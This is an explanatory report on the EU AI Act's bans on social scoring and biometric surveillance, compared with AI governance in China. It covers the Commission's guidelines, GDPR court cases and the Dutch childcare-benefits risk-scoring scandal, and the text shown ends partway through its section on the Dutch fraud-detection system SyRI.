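# The EU AI Act's Bans on Social Scoring and Biometric Surveillance, Compared with AI Governance in China

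## How the EU bans AI practices and how China makes its AI rules

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Most of its text covers AI systems that companies may sell and use once they meet certain duties, but Article 5 bans some uses of AI outright. These include most live facial recognition by police and some forms of social scoring, which means rating people over time by their behaviour or personal traits. China permits its state to do much of what Article 5 forbids. It also regulates AI heavily, and it has its own limits on facial recognition and on the blacklists of its social credit system, a collection of records and ratings meant to reward compliance and punish breaches. The EU's bans are in one statute that covers both companies and public authorities, while China's rules come from several party and state bodies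 and vary in whom they bind.

### Four tiers of risk

The main official commentary on Article 5 is the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) ("the Guidelines"), which describes four tiers of risk. Article 5 bans practices with an unacceptable risk. High-risk systems, such as AI for hiring, credit scoring or police work, may be sold if their makers manage the risks, document the system and provide for human oversight. Some other systems are subject only to transparency duties. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), chatbots have had to tell users that they are dealing with AI since 2 August 2026, and deepfakes have had to carry a label. The Act doesn't regulate the remaining systems, but it encourages voluntary codes of conduct.

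The high-risk duties do not apply yet, because a 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028. An AI credit-scoring tool that narrowly avoids the ban on social scoring does not have to meet those duties for another year, though data protection law still applies to it.

Article 5 prohibits practices, whereas the high-risk chapter classifies systems. *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, an analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, treats this difference as central. For example, a call centre breaks the law if it tracks anger among its staff with software that infers emotions from faces. A hospital may use the same software for a medical reason, and a shop may use it on customers if the duties for high-risk systems are met. The harm depends on the setting, in this case on the power an employer has over employees.

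This drafting also lets the bans apply to products that Article 5 does not name, including general-purpose chatbots, but it means that a seller may not know whether its product will be used in a prohibited practice. Under the Guidelines, the seller of a general emotion-recognition tool should prohibit the banned uses in its terms and act when it learns of misuse.

Article 5(1) now contains ten prohibitions. The table follows the amended text in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a version of the Act marked up by the law firm Osborne Clarke.

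| Point | Prohibited practice |
|---|---|
| (a) | Manipulating or deceiving people in ways that distort their behaviour and risk significant harm |
| (b) | Exploiting age, disability or social or economic hardship to similar effect |
| (ba) | Making realistic intimate material of an identifiable person without explicit consent |
| (bb) | Making child sexual abuse material |
| (c) | Social scoring that leads to bad treatment out of context, unjustified or disproportionate |
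| (d) | Predicting that a person will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits |
| (e) | Building facial recognition databases by untargeted scraping of the internet or CCTV |
| (f) | Inferring emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons |
| (g) | Sorting individuals by biometric data to infer race, politics, union membership, beliefs or sexuality |
| (h) | Live remote biometric identification in public spaces for law enforcement, with three exceptions |

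Each line summarizes a longer definition, and whether a ban applies depends on the details. *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the Bundesnetzagentur, a German regulator, stresses that a ban applies only if every element of its definition is met.

### Why the EU chose bans

Lawmakers assumed that safeguards could make high-risk systems acceptable, but not the practices banned in Article 5. The preamble gives the reason in *Recital 28*, available in the European Commission's official online edition. It describes manipulative, exploitative and social control practices as "particularly harmful and abusive" and says they contradict the Charter of Fundamental Rights, the EU's bill of rights, and the Union's values of human dignity, freedom, equality, democracy and the rule of law. From the Charter, the recital names non-discrimination, data protection, privacy and the rights of the child. The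 European Commission ties these to Articles 21, 8, 7 and 24 and adds others, including freedom of expression (Article 11), freedom of assembly (Article 12) and the presumption of innocence (Article 48).

The recital gives little argument for its claims. Dignity and equality can also count against systems that the Act merely regulates, such as AI that assesses claims for welfare benefits, so these values alone cannot explain why the Act bans some practices and not others. The wording of the individual bans explains more, since most apply only under a further condition, such as significant harm, a workplace setting or a disproportionate penalty. The Guidelines' phrase that such practices violate rights "by their inherent nature" also fits poorly with the exceptions for police in point (h). If live identification were wrong in itself, a search for a missing person would not justify it. The bans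 seem closer to a judgement that the harm usually outweighs the benefit, with exceptions where lawmakers thought it did not.

The list of bans can change, since the Commission must review it every year. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the text of the Digital Omnibus, gives the spread of AI-made intimate images as the reason for adding points (ba) and (bb). It acknowledges that these two bans restrict freedom of expression and the freedom to run a business, but says the restriction is proportionate.

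### Whom the bans bind

The AI Act is built on product safety law, so even a ban on social scoring by public authorities contains phrases about markets. The Act's two main roles are the provider, who develops an AI system and puts it on the market or into service, and the deployer, who uses a system under its own authority. A ministry that builds a scoring tool for itself is both provider and deployer. Its employees don't take on either role by operating the tool on the ministry's instructions.

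"Placing on the market" means first supplying a system in the EU in the course of business, whether paid or free. Access through the cloud or a programming interface counts. "Putting into service" means supplying a system for first use, either to a deployer or for the provider's own use. One example in the Guidelines is a public authority that develops a system in-house to predict fraud among recipients of household allowances and then starts running it. The Act does not define "use", but the Commission interprets it broadly to include any later deployment and any misuse, so an employer who monitors staff emotions breaks the law even if the supplier's contract did not mention this.

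Nine of the ten bans cover all three acts, but point (h) covers only use. A company can therefore sell a live face-matching system to a European police force without breaching Article 5. The police breach it if they run the system outside the exceptions.

The Act covers providers that supply the EU market, wherever they are based. It also covers providers and deployers outside the EU if people in the EU use the system's output. A Chinese firm that sells facial recognition in Germany must therefore obey Article 5, but a Chinese police force that runs the same product at home need not. Comparing Chinese practice with the bans shows what their wording covers, but does not imply that any Chinese authority has broken EU law.

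### What falls outside

The Act does not apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. This exemption depends on the purpose and applies regardless of who operates the system. For example, the European Commission says the Act does not cover a private operator's use of live facial recognition when an intelligence agency hires it to do that work. The Act does cover AI that police use to fight crime, as well as "dual use" products that a company offers for both policing and national security.

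The EU's Court of Justice has described national security as the protection of the state's essential functions, including protection against terrorism. Road safety, for example, does not qualify. The court has also held that a government cannot escape EU law merely by invoking national security. The boundary is still unclear for terrorism, which is both a crime and a threat to national security. Point (h) could therefore apply to cameras when the police run them but not when an intelligence service runs the same cameras.

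The Act does not apply to systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research, or to research, testing and development on any system before it reaches the market or enters service. The second exclusion does not cover tests in real-world conditions, so a town testing facial recognition on volunteers in the streets during carnival must follow the Act's rules for such systems, unless it uses one of the special testing regimes.

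The Future of Privacy Forum sees a contradiction between the Guidelines, which count "in-house development" as part of putting a system into service, and the Act, which exempts development. The most likely way to reconcile them is that an organisation may build and test a system freely until it first relies on it for real work, but no court has confirmed this.

The duties of deployers also do not apply to private individuals who use AI for purely personal purposes, such as a face-recognising camera at the front door. Article 5 does apply to AI systems released as open source. Ireland and Denmark have partial opt-outs under the EU treaties. Ireland may decline the rules on live identification by police, and Denmark may decline the bans that rest on the EU's data protection powers in law enforcement.

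### Dates, fines and enforcers

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. The original eight bans have applied since 2 February 2025 and the rules on penalties since 2 August 2025, so the bans carried no fines under the Act for their first six months. Points (ba) and (bb) began to apply on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

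The Act's highest fines are for breaches of Article 5. They can reach €35 million or, for a company, 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €2 billion could therefore be fined up to €140 million. For a company with a turnover below €500 million, the maximum is €35 million.

For small and medium-sized firms, including start-ups, the maximum fine is the lower of the two figures. A start-up with a turnover of €10 million can be fined at most €700,000. The Digital Omnibus extended this rule to "small mid-caps", firms that have just outgrown the small-business category, but only for lesser breaches. A small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million that breaks Article 5 can still be fined up to €35 million, which is 35% of its annual turnover. Actual fines may be lower, as the authority must consider factors such as intent, the number of people affected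 and the company's cooperation.

Each member state decides how far, if at all, its public authorities can be fined, and fines on EU institutions are capped at €1.5 million. The ban in point (h) concerns only law enforcement, so the police forces it mainly addresses might not face the Act's heaviest penalty.

National market surveillance authorities enforce most of the bans, and anyone with grounds to suspect a breach may complain to them. Some countries divide the work among several regulators. Ireland's draft law of February 2026, for example, assigned enforcement in financial services to the central bank and in workplaces to the Workplace Relations Commission. The European Commission's AI Office supervises certain systems, including AI embedded in the largest online platforms.

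### The standing of the Guidelines

The Commission published the Guidelines on 4 February 2025, two days after the bans took effect, and issued them in all EU languages on 29 July 2025. The Guidelines are not binding. The European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) states that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Guidelines have practical weight because national authorities should draw on them, but a company that relies on one of their examples has no guarantee that a court will agree.

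The Guidelines say authorities should read the bans narrowly because the fines are so high, which affects every borderline case. A practice that falls outside the bans can still be illegal under other laws, such as the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law.

### How Chinese rules arise

Chinese AI governance starts with policy documents. The Communist Party's leadership and the State Council, China's cabinet, issue plans and opinions that set goals for officials. Examples include the State Council's 2014 outline for the social credit system and its 2017 plan for the AI industry. Courts do not enforce these documents, but ministries and local governments write rules and spend money to carry them out, so a plan can change practice well before any statute does.

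China's national legislature, the National People's Congress, passes some statutes, but its Standing Committee, which meets throughout the year, passes more of them. The most relevant statute here is the Personal Information Protection Law of 2021. The State Council's administrative regulations rank below statutes, and the "measures" and "provisions" of individual ministries and agencies rank below those regulations.

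Much of the detail on AI is in rules at this lowest level. Their main author is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which is both a party office and a state regulator. The CAC can make rules quickly, as it did in 2023, when its rules on generative AI took effect about four months after the public draft. The AI Act took more than three years from proposal to adoption.

A Chinese rule can bind companies tightly and still leave state organs some freedom to act, for several reasons. Some measures address only businesses that offer a service to the public. The generative AI rules, for example, do not cover an organisation that uses such a system only internally. A CAC measure also ranks below a statute, so it cannot take away a power that a statute has given the police. The police ministry sometimes co-writes the rules too, as it did with the facial recognition measures in force since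 June 2025.

China's Personal Information Protection Law covers state organs but holds them to looser rules. They may process personal data without consent where their legal duties require it, and they need not inform people where doing so would impede those duties. A company that seriously violates the law risks a fine of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover. If a state organ violates it, the body above it can order a correction and discipline the officials responsible. EU member states may also exempt their own authorities from fines. A larger difference is that Chinese courts can hear suits against government agencies but cannot annul a statute or a ministry's measures.

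## The EU ban on social scoring

Commentators often describe Article 5(1)(c) as Europe's answer to social credit in China, but its text does not mention China and does not forbid scoring as such. Banks may still score borrowers, and insurers may still score drivers. A practice breaks the law only if it meets five conditions, which the European Commission groups into three in its Guidelines:

1. Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
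2. The system evaluates or classifies people, or groups of people, "over a certain period of time".
3. It does so from their social behaviour or from their personal or personality characteristics, whether known, inferred or predicted.
4. The resulting score leads to detrimental or unfavourable treatment.
5. The treatment occurs in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from, or it is unjustified or disproportionate to the behaviour.

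Nearly every score of a person draws on behaviour or personal traits, so most disputes will probably be about the treatment that follows.

### From public authorities to companies

The ban in the Commission's first proposal, from April 2021, applied only to public authorities and those acting on their behalf, and only to scores of people's "trustworthiness". It already listed the two kinds of bad treatment.

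Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021), in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, saw no clear reason to limit the ban to the public sector. Private firms control deliveries, telecommunications and transport, and a person they exclude can suffer as badly as one who loses a state service. The limit also made it unclear whether LinkedIn, for example, would be liable for supplying all its customers with a ranking of freelancers by trustworthiness if a public body relied on it.

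The European Parliament and the member states dropped both limits during the negotiations. The final text covers companies as well as authorities and refers to social behaviour and personal characteristics instead of trustworthiness. The European Commission now argues that people depend on public services and have little power against the state, but that companies increasingly score people too and can do similar harm.

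The second change may have widened the ban less than it seems to. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius thought "trustworthiness" already covered many kinds of score, since people can be untrustworthy through incompetence as well as bad faith. Still, it was the only word in the draft that suggested judgements of character. The final definition of scoring does not distinguish social scores from ordinary ones, so that distinction depends on the conditions about treatment.

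Lawmakers explained in Recital 31 of the Act that they feared social scoring would discriminate against some groups and exclude them, and could violate dignity, equality and justice. The EU's data protection authorities had also supported a ban. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, they warned in June 2021 that social scoring can lead to discrimination and is contrary to the EU's fundamental values.

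The phrase "social control" comes from the Commission's Guidelines, which pair it with surveillance, and does not appear in the recital. Unlike exclusion, which harms people with low scores, social control also affects people with high scores, who may change how they live because someone is rating them. The ban addresses social control only indirectly, because it applies only when someone is treated badly. A scheme that made everyone more obedient without treating anyone worse would not breach Article 5(1)(c).

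### What counts as scoring

The ban applies only to AI systems, which the Act defines by their ability to infer from inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions or recommendations. Its preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. A town that used a spreadsheet to deduct ten points for every unpaid fine would therefore probably fall outside the ban, however harshly it treated residents with low totals. Points schemes in Chinese cities raise the same question of whether the software counts as AI.

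When passengers rate a driver or guests rate a host on a platform, the average rating is just a summary of human opinions, and the European Commission notes that calculating it need not involve AI. The ban could apply if an AI system combines the ratings with other information to evaluate the driver or host.

A score can be a number, a ranking or a label. "Evaluation" implies some judgement about a person, while "classification" is wider and can include sorting people by age, sex or height. Evaluation overlaps with "profiling", which EU data protection law defines as the automated use of personal data to assess or predict things such as someone's health, reliability or performance at work.

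The European Commission takes "over a certain period of time" to mean that the data must span a period, so a score calculated from several years of records can qualify even if the system rates each person only once. A one-off grade from one specific setting normally does not qualify. In one of the Commission's examples, an asylum authority uses cameras and motion sensors in refugee camps to assess which migrants might abscond. This system meets the time condition if its data cover a period and it evaluates individuals, and the ban may apply if it also meets the other conditions.

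The Commission reads "social behaviour" broadly, to include volunteering, paying debts and obeying traffic rules. Personal characteristics include income, health, address, family situation and the type of car someone drives. Some of these are facts that a person can check, but an AI system may infer others or predict them from patterns, and a prediction can be wrong. The Commission thinks this difference may matter when a regulator judges whether a score is fair.

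### Scores made by one body and used by another

The ban applies only if the score leads to the bad treatment. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius expected this to be a weak point, because the seller of a scoring system would blame the authority that used it, the authority would reply that the score had never fully determined its decision, and nobody would clearly be liable.

The European Commission tries to prevent this in two ways. First, it says the ban can still apply when officials combine a score with their own assessment of other facts, provided that the AI-generated score plays "a sufficiently important role" in the final decision. Second, it says the ban applies before any harm has happened if the system is meant to produce such treatment or is capable of it, because the ban covers sellers as well as users. Article 5(1)(c) does not state either point explicitly, so both depend on whether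 courts accept the Commission's reading.

The closest precedent is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union usually called the SCHUFA judgment. It concerns the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), not the AI Act. SCHUFA is a private German company that informs businesses about consumers' creditworthiness. It puts a person in a group with similar characteristics and assumes that the person will behave as the group has.

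A lender refused a loan to a woman identified as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and asked it to erase some that she considered wrong. The company disclosed her score and explained in broad terms how it calculated scores, but it kept the individual factors and their weights secret. It also said that its customers made the decisions. The data protection regulator in Hesse rejected her complaint, and she went to an administrative court in Wiesbaden, which referred the case to the Court of Justice.

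Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that relies solely on automated processing and affects them significantly. SCHUFA argued in effect that it prepared decisions but did not make them. The Court of Justice of the European Union saw that this would leave a gap, because the bank would have to explain the score but would generally lack the information to do so, and SCHUFA, which had the information, would have no duty to explain. The court therefore held that producing the score is itself a decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it. Such scoring is forbidden unless it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person explicitly consents.

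This result depended on the Wiesbaden court's finding that banks refused the loan in almost all cases when SCHUFA reported a low score. According to a commentary on the legal blog Verfassungsblog (2023), this finding is why the score counted as a decision. A score that lenders treated as one consideration among many might not count.

The European Commission concludes that, under the AI Act, credit scoring like SCHUFA's can count as an evaluation of people, and that a score can lead to bad treatment even if one organisation produces it and another acts on it. The Commission gives the example of a public authority that buys creditworthiness scores from a company. The ban binds both providers and deployers, so neither can avoid it simply by blaming the other.

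Article 22 of the GDPR applies only to solely automated decisions, so a lender may be able to avoid it by having an employee genuinely review each case. Such a review would not necessarily avoid the AI Act's ban, which only requires the score to be important enough to the decision. Unlike Article 22, Article 5(1)(c) of the AI Act also has no exception for consent or contracts. The Future of Privacy Forum asks which law would prevail if a practice met an exception in Article 22 but fell under an AI Act ban, given that the AI Act "shall not affect" the GDPR. No court has settled this, but both laws probably apply, since the exceptions in Article 22 lift only the prohibition in that article.

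A later GDPR case makes scores easier to challenge. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that in *CK v Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice held that people are entitled to meaningful information about the procedures and principles behind an automated score. Someone who suspects that a company scored them using data from an unrelated part of their life will often need this information to show it.

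### Two alternative grounds

The ban applies only if the score leads to "detrimental or unfavourable" treatment. The European Commission interprets detrimental treatment as involving some harm, whereas unfavourable treatment only requires that someone be treated worse than others, for instance when a tax office picks them for an extra inspection. The person doesn't have to belong to a group that discrimination law protects.

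The ban applies only if the bad treatment occurs in an unrelated context or is unjustified or disproportionate. Either condition is enough, because the Act refers to "either or both".

The first alternative can apply even if the treatment is mild. In one example from the Guidelines, a tax authority uses AI to select tax returns for closer inspection. The system uses income and property, which are relevant, but also taxpayers' social habits and internet connections. The consequence is only an inspection, yet the Commission considers the practice prohibited because of where some of the data came from.

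Another example is a public labour agency that scores unemployed people to decide who should get support. It uses age and education, which are relevant, but also marital status, chronic illness and addiction. Poland abandoned a similar system after it was found unconstitutional. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius thought the 2021 draft would probably also prohibit public employers from screening job applicants through automated checks of their social media. Since the final text covers companies, the same reasoning would extend to private employers.

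The second alternative can apply even if all the data come from a related context. Suppose a car insurer cancelled a policy because its AI system had detected one minor case of speeding. Driving data are clearly related to car insurance, but the penalty could still be disproportionate. The European Commission would compare the severity of the consequences with the gravity of the behaviour. Treatment can also be unjustified because it has no legitimate aim.

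Rewarding some people can count as treating others badly. If a housing office gives priority to people with high scores, others wait longer. But the Commission accepts an online shop that gives faster refunds to customers who buy often and return little, partly because everyone else keeps the standard returns process. The difference seems to be whether people without the reward still get what they would otherwise have had, which is rarely true of scarce goods such as housing.

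### Library books, loans and driving data

In the Guidelines' example that most resembles popular accounts of Chinese social credit, a municipality scores its residents' trustworthiness. It counts insufficient volunteering, late library books, rubbish left out on the wrong day and late local tax payments. Residents with low scores lose public benefits and face closer surveillance or other serious penalties. The following table compares this scheme with other cases in the Guidelines.

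| Who scores | Data | Consequence | Commission's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Municipality | Volunteering, library returns, rubbish, local taxes | Loss of benefits, surveillance | Prohibited |
| Life insurer | Unrelated spending data from a bank | Refusal or higher premium | Prohibited |
| Lender or credit agency | Income, expenses, other finances | Credit score used in lending | Allowed if it follows consumer credit law |
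| Car insurer | Speeding and unsafe driving, recorded by a device in the car | Higher premium | Allowed if the increase fits the risk |
| Online shop | Purchases and returns | Faster refunds for good customers | Allowed |

The municipality may still penalise each of these acts separately. It can charge interest on late taxes, and a library can refuse to lend more books to someone who returns them late. The scheme is unlawful because the town adds up minor failings from different parts of life and uses the total to take away something as important as benefits. The European Commission lists it as an example of disproportionate treatment, but it would probably also fail the test of unrelated contexts, since late library books have nothing to do with eligibility for benefits.

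Lawful credit scoring differs from banned social scoring mainly because another law already specifies which data are relevant. The EU's Consumer Credit Directive of 2023 requires lenders to assess consumers from their income, expenses and other financial circumstances. It prohibits them from using special categories of data, such as health and religion, or information from social networks. A lender that follows these rules has a good argument that its data are related to the credit decision and its purpose is legitimate. By contrast, the Commission considers that the AI Act prohibits a credit agency from using unrelated personal characteristics to decide who gets a housing loan.

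The Guidelines cite no such detailed directive for car insurance based on telematics, meaning data from a device that records how someone drives. The argument here is more direct, because speeding raises the risk of an accident and the premium covers that risk. Both insurers in the table may raise a customer's premium, but only the car insurer bases the increase on the behaviour it insures.

Some of the Commission's other examples are less convincing. The Commission accepts using data about people's behaviour in refugee camps to make decisions on resettlement or employment, because such data are "relevant for the purpose of assessment" and migration law provides safeguards. It does not explain why obedience in a camp is relevant to whether someone should get a job.

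### Companies and other legal entities

The ban protects natural persons and groups of them, so scores for companies and other legal entities are in principle outside it, even if those scores affect people indirectly. For example, a government may score municipalities and allocate money accordingly, although this will affect residents of towns with low scores.

The ban generally does not cover scores of legal entities, but the European Commission makes an exception for scores that aggregate evaluations of individuals, such as a company's employees or a school's students, and then directly affect those individuals. An authority may use AI to rate a factory by its emissions. The ban could apply if the authority rated the factory by its workers' private conduct and then denied those workers a benefit. Sole traders probably count as natural persons, since the law does not separate them from their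 businesses.

This exclusion is important for the comparison with China, where company ratings make up a large part of the social credit system.

### Whether the ban is too vague

A company cannot always tell in advance whether two contexts are related. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius illustrated this in 2021 with credit card records and welfare support. On a narrow view, an authority assessing welfare claims could use only data from people's dealings with public authorities. On a wide view, card payments and benefits share a context because both involve flows of money. They concluded that lawmakers still had to do more to make the provision "clearly applicable to anything".

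The final text did not define "context", and the Guidelines only partly fill the gap. The Commission often asks whether data are relevant to the purpose of a score, which is not quite the Act's test. Suppose a lender finds that people who buy groceries late at night default more often. The shopping data are statistically relevant to repayment, but they come from a different part of life. If relevance were enough, a scorer could justify using almost any data that predicted well enough. The Commission presumably does not intend this, since it also refers to people's reasonable expectations and to laws that limit which data a scorer may use. It could have made this clearer by treating accuracy and context as separate questions.

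The Commission has also shifted the boundary between the two grounds. In 2021, according to Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius, it gave the example of a system that looks for children at risk based on trivial facts, such as a parent's missed doctor's appointment, and presented this as a problem of context. In its 2025 Guidelines, the Commission uses a similar system, in which authorities take children from their families after minor lapses, as an example of disproportionate treatment. The shift has little effect on the outcome because either ground is enough, but it suggests that the Commission finds the two hard to separate.

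"Disproportionate" is vague too. The European Commission tells authorities to consider all the circumstances, including general ethical considerations and principles of social justice, on which reasonable people disagree. Companies might want a clearer standard, since breaking the ban can bring the Act's highest fines.

One reply is that judges have applied the proportionality test in EU law for decades, to matters as varied as trade restrictions and police powers. A precise list of forbidden data would also be easy to evade. If a regulator investigates, the European Commission expects the provider and deployer to show that their data are related to the purpose and that the treatment is justified, which gives them an incentive to record their reasoning before anyone complains. The Commission adds that complying with the duties for high-risk systems may help to keep a score lawful, although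 this is less useful at present because those duties do not apply yet.

These replies work well for obvious cases such as the municipality, but less well for a lender or landlord that uses an unusual source of data. An EU directive lists the information relevant to consumer credit, but no comparable EU law covers tenant screening. The ban is therefore least predictable in areas with little other legislation, where people may also need it most.

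### Whether lawful purposes swallow the ban

According to Recital 31, the ban should not affect lawful evaluations that serve "a specific purpose in accordance with Union and national law". This could become a large loophole. A national parliament might order a ministry to score citizens for some stated purpose, and the ministry could call its scoring lawful. The wording is also somewhat circular, since a practice that Article 5 prohibits is not in accordance with Union law.

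Several limits narrow this loophole. The Court of Justice has often held that a recital can help interpret a law but cannot override its articles. National law must also comply with EU law. The European Commission exempts a score with a lawful purpose only if the data come from a related context and any unfavourable treatment is justified and proportionate. A national statute would therefore not exempt from the ban the municipality that penalises people for late library books.

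On this reading, though, the exemption adds almost nothing to the conditions of the ban and probably serves mainly to reassure banks, insurers and fraud investigators. A weaker version of the objection still holds, because the Commission treats compliance with a detailed sectoral law as a strong sign that a practice is allowed. Regulators that follow the Commission's advice may hesitate to question a score once a legislature has approved the data behind it.

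CAIDP Europe, the European branch of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, called for an unambiguous ban without loopholes when the Dutch data protection authority consulted the public on the ban. Such a ban probably could not work without a test of relevance or proportionality, because it would also stop lenders from checking income.

The ban also overlaps with the GDPR, which raises doubts about how much it adds. The Future of Privacy Forum links the condition about unrelated contexts to the GDPR's principle of purpose limitation, which bars organisations from reusing personal data in ways incompatible with the original purpose. Many prohibited scores would breach that principle anyway. The AI Act goes further in some respects. It applies to companies that sell scoring systems but don't process personal data themselves, and its maximum fine is 7% of turnover, compared with 4% under the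 GDPR. It can also prohibit a disproportionate penalty even when the scorer obtained and used the data lawfully.

### Enforcement so far

The Future of Privacy Forum wrote in early 2026 that no authority had announced any action under the social scoring ban. The *OQ* and *Dun & Bradstreet* cases concern the GDPR, so they offer guidance on scoring but do not settle what Article 5(1)(c) means.

Most member states told the European Commission that they saw no need to change the list of bans, according to its first annual review, *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026). They explained that they had little practical experience with the bans and few concrete cases to judge them by. Some had not yet finished designating their enforcement authorities.

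Sources differ on when enforcement began because the Act introduced it in stages. The penalty rules have applied since August 2025, the date the Future of Privacy Forum uses. The European Commission gives 2 August 2026, when the chapter on market surveillance began to apply. A month later, Denmark's digital agency, Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, announced in *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* (2026) that it had completed its first inspections for prohibited AI practices, including in the telemarketing industry.

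## Welfare-fraud scoring in the Netherlands

From April 2013 to November 2019, the Dutch tax authority used a "risk classification model" to score people who applied for childcare or housing benefits. This is the European case that most resembles what Article 5(1)(c) forbids, though it ended before the ban existed. The model selected some of the families who suffered in the childcare benefits scandal, in which officials accused parents of fraud, often wrongly, and reclaimed money that many could not repay. Unlike a points scheme in a Chinese city, which is meant to change how residents behave, the Dutch model worked out of public view and was used to choose whose applications to check.

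### How the model selected files

The Dutch state pays part of parents' childcare costs, up to 96% for families on low incomes. It pays in advance and calculates the exact entitlement later, so an error in an application can leave parents with a large debt. The model was meant to find such errors early.

The finance ministry explained the method in a letter to parliament (Ministerie van Financiën, 2021). Staff gave the model thousands of old applications that caseworkers had already judged correct or incorrect. From these, the model learned which indicators separated the two groups and assigned each a weight. It might learn, for example, that errors were more common when the childcare was over 10 kilometres from the family's home. Staff regularly added new examples, which changed the weights.

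Each month the model gave every pending decision a score from 0 to 1. The average was 0.05, and more than 90% scored below 0.2. Caseworkers then checked as many of the highest-scoring files as they had time for.

The indicators for childcare benefit included income, debts from earlier benefits, the number and ages of children, and whether the applicant had a partner. The Ministerie van Financiën's list, *Indicatoren gebruikt bij het risicoclassificatiemodel voor kinderopvangtoeslag door de jaren heen*, also includes house moves and the number of people registered at the address.

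Another indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Not having it raised the score, but dual nationals with a Dutch passport counted as Dutch. The benefits office included the indicator partly because of a recent fraud case involving Bulgarians and partly because staff had found more errors in applications from non-Dutch people. The office removed the indicator from the childcare model in October 2018, when nationality no longer predicted much.

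The model also used the age of the applicant's citizen service number, which shows roughly how long an immigrant has lived in the country. *Analyse risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen*, an April 2022 analysis by the Ministerie van Financiën, gives a median age for this number of 2 years among people selected for childcare checks and 28 years among all recipients. The table gives other differences from that analysis and the ministry's accompanying figures.

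| Childcare benefit | Selected for checks | All recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Without Dutch nationality | 21% | 4% |
| Applicant's average yearly income | €14,948 | €38,485 |
| With a partner | 23% | 86% |
| On social assistance | 19% | 2% |

Bias does not explain all of these gaps, because families on low incomes receive the largest benefits and so their errors can lead to the largest repayments. But the ministry conceded that it could not rule out bias. Equinet, the European network of equality bodies, published figures on people of foreign descent, a wider group that includes Dutch citizens. Their odds of selection by the model were 8.4 times those of other people in 2014 and 5.7 times in 2018.

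Official figures for the number of checks conflict. According to the Dutch data protection authority's *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2021), caseworkers received the 100 highest-scoring childcare applications each month. The ministry's later total of about 26,000 childcare checks from 2014 to 2019 averages more than 350 a month.

### From a high score to a debt

The model selected files for review but did not refuse benefits itself. A caseworker checked each selected file and could ask for documents, but knew neither the score nor why the file had been selected. During the check, new applicants sometimes waited months for their first payment, and existing recipients kept their old amount but did not get any increase they had requested.

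The greatest harm came from how strictly officials then applied the law. Ministerie van Financiën (2022) acknowledged that, until the end of 2019, this strictness allowed them to stop and reclaim a childcare benefit because information was missing or the parent had not paid a small part of their own contribution. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), a missing signature was enough for officials to reclaim the whole benefit, and families could owe tens of thousands of euros.

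Officials could also label a parent a fraudster for even a small error. If the parent had received more than €10,000 in a year or owed more than €3,000, the authority automatically assumed intent or gross negligence and refused to let them repay in instalments. The authority had an incentive to reclaim as much as possible, because the recovered money had to cover its fraud detection costs. Some families lost their homes, and some parents divorced or became mentally ill. In December 2020, a parliamentary committee called the injustice unprecedented, and the government resigned the following month.

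The model's share of this harm is less clear. The benefits office, Dienst Toeslagen, studied the question in *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024). The model had selected almost 93,000 applications from more than 80,000 people, and caseworkers reduced or stopped the benefit in 60 to 70% of cases. About 5,500 of these people are also officially recognised victims of the scandal.

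The study compared 1,200 files that the model had selected with 1,200 that officials had selected in other ways, and found no sign that caseworkers treated the first group more harshly. However, the comparison group for housing benefit proved unsuitable, and the one for childcare consisted of people whom the office already considered risky because their benefits were high. The study also did not assess whether the model's selections were justified. Still, its results suggest that the law and the office's habits made the treatment harsh, and that the model mainly influenced who received it.

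According to Amnesty International, 42,000 parents had come forward as victims by June 2021, and 19,000 of them had received at least €30,000 in compensation. Even 19,000 is far above 5,500, which also suggests that officials found most victims without the model.

In November 2021 the data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, fined the finance minister €2.75 million: €1 million for the nationality indicator, €750,000 for storing the second nationalities of Dutch citizens, and €1 million for using nationality to search for organised fraud. In one such search, the benefits office retrieved data on about 6,000 Ghanaian applicants after a warning that concerned at most 150 people. The authority also criticised the head of the tax authority for stating in 2017 that nationality was not a selection criterion. The benefits office corrected that statement only in 2019.

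A second fine concerned a fraud blacklist called FSV. The fine was €3.7 million, according to a document from the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found that the tax authority had recorded at least 244,273 people and 30,000 business owners on the blacklist.

### SyRI

The Dutch government had another fraud-detection system, System Risk Indication (SyRI), which linked data from across government to predict who might commit benefit or tax fraud. It was separate from the childcare model, which the benefits office ran for its own two benefits. Human Rights Watch's *Dutch Ruling a Victory for Rights of the Poor* (2020) describes SyRI as treating people who need social security as suspects.

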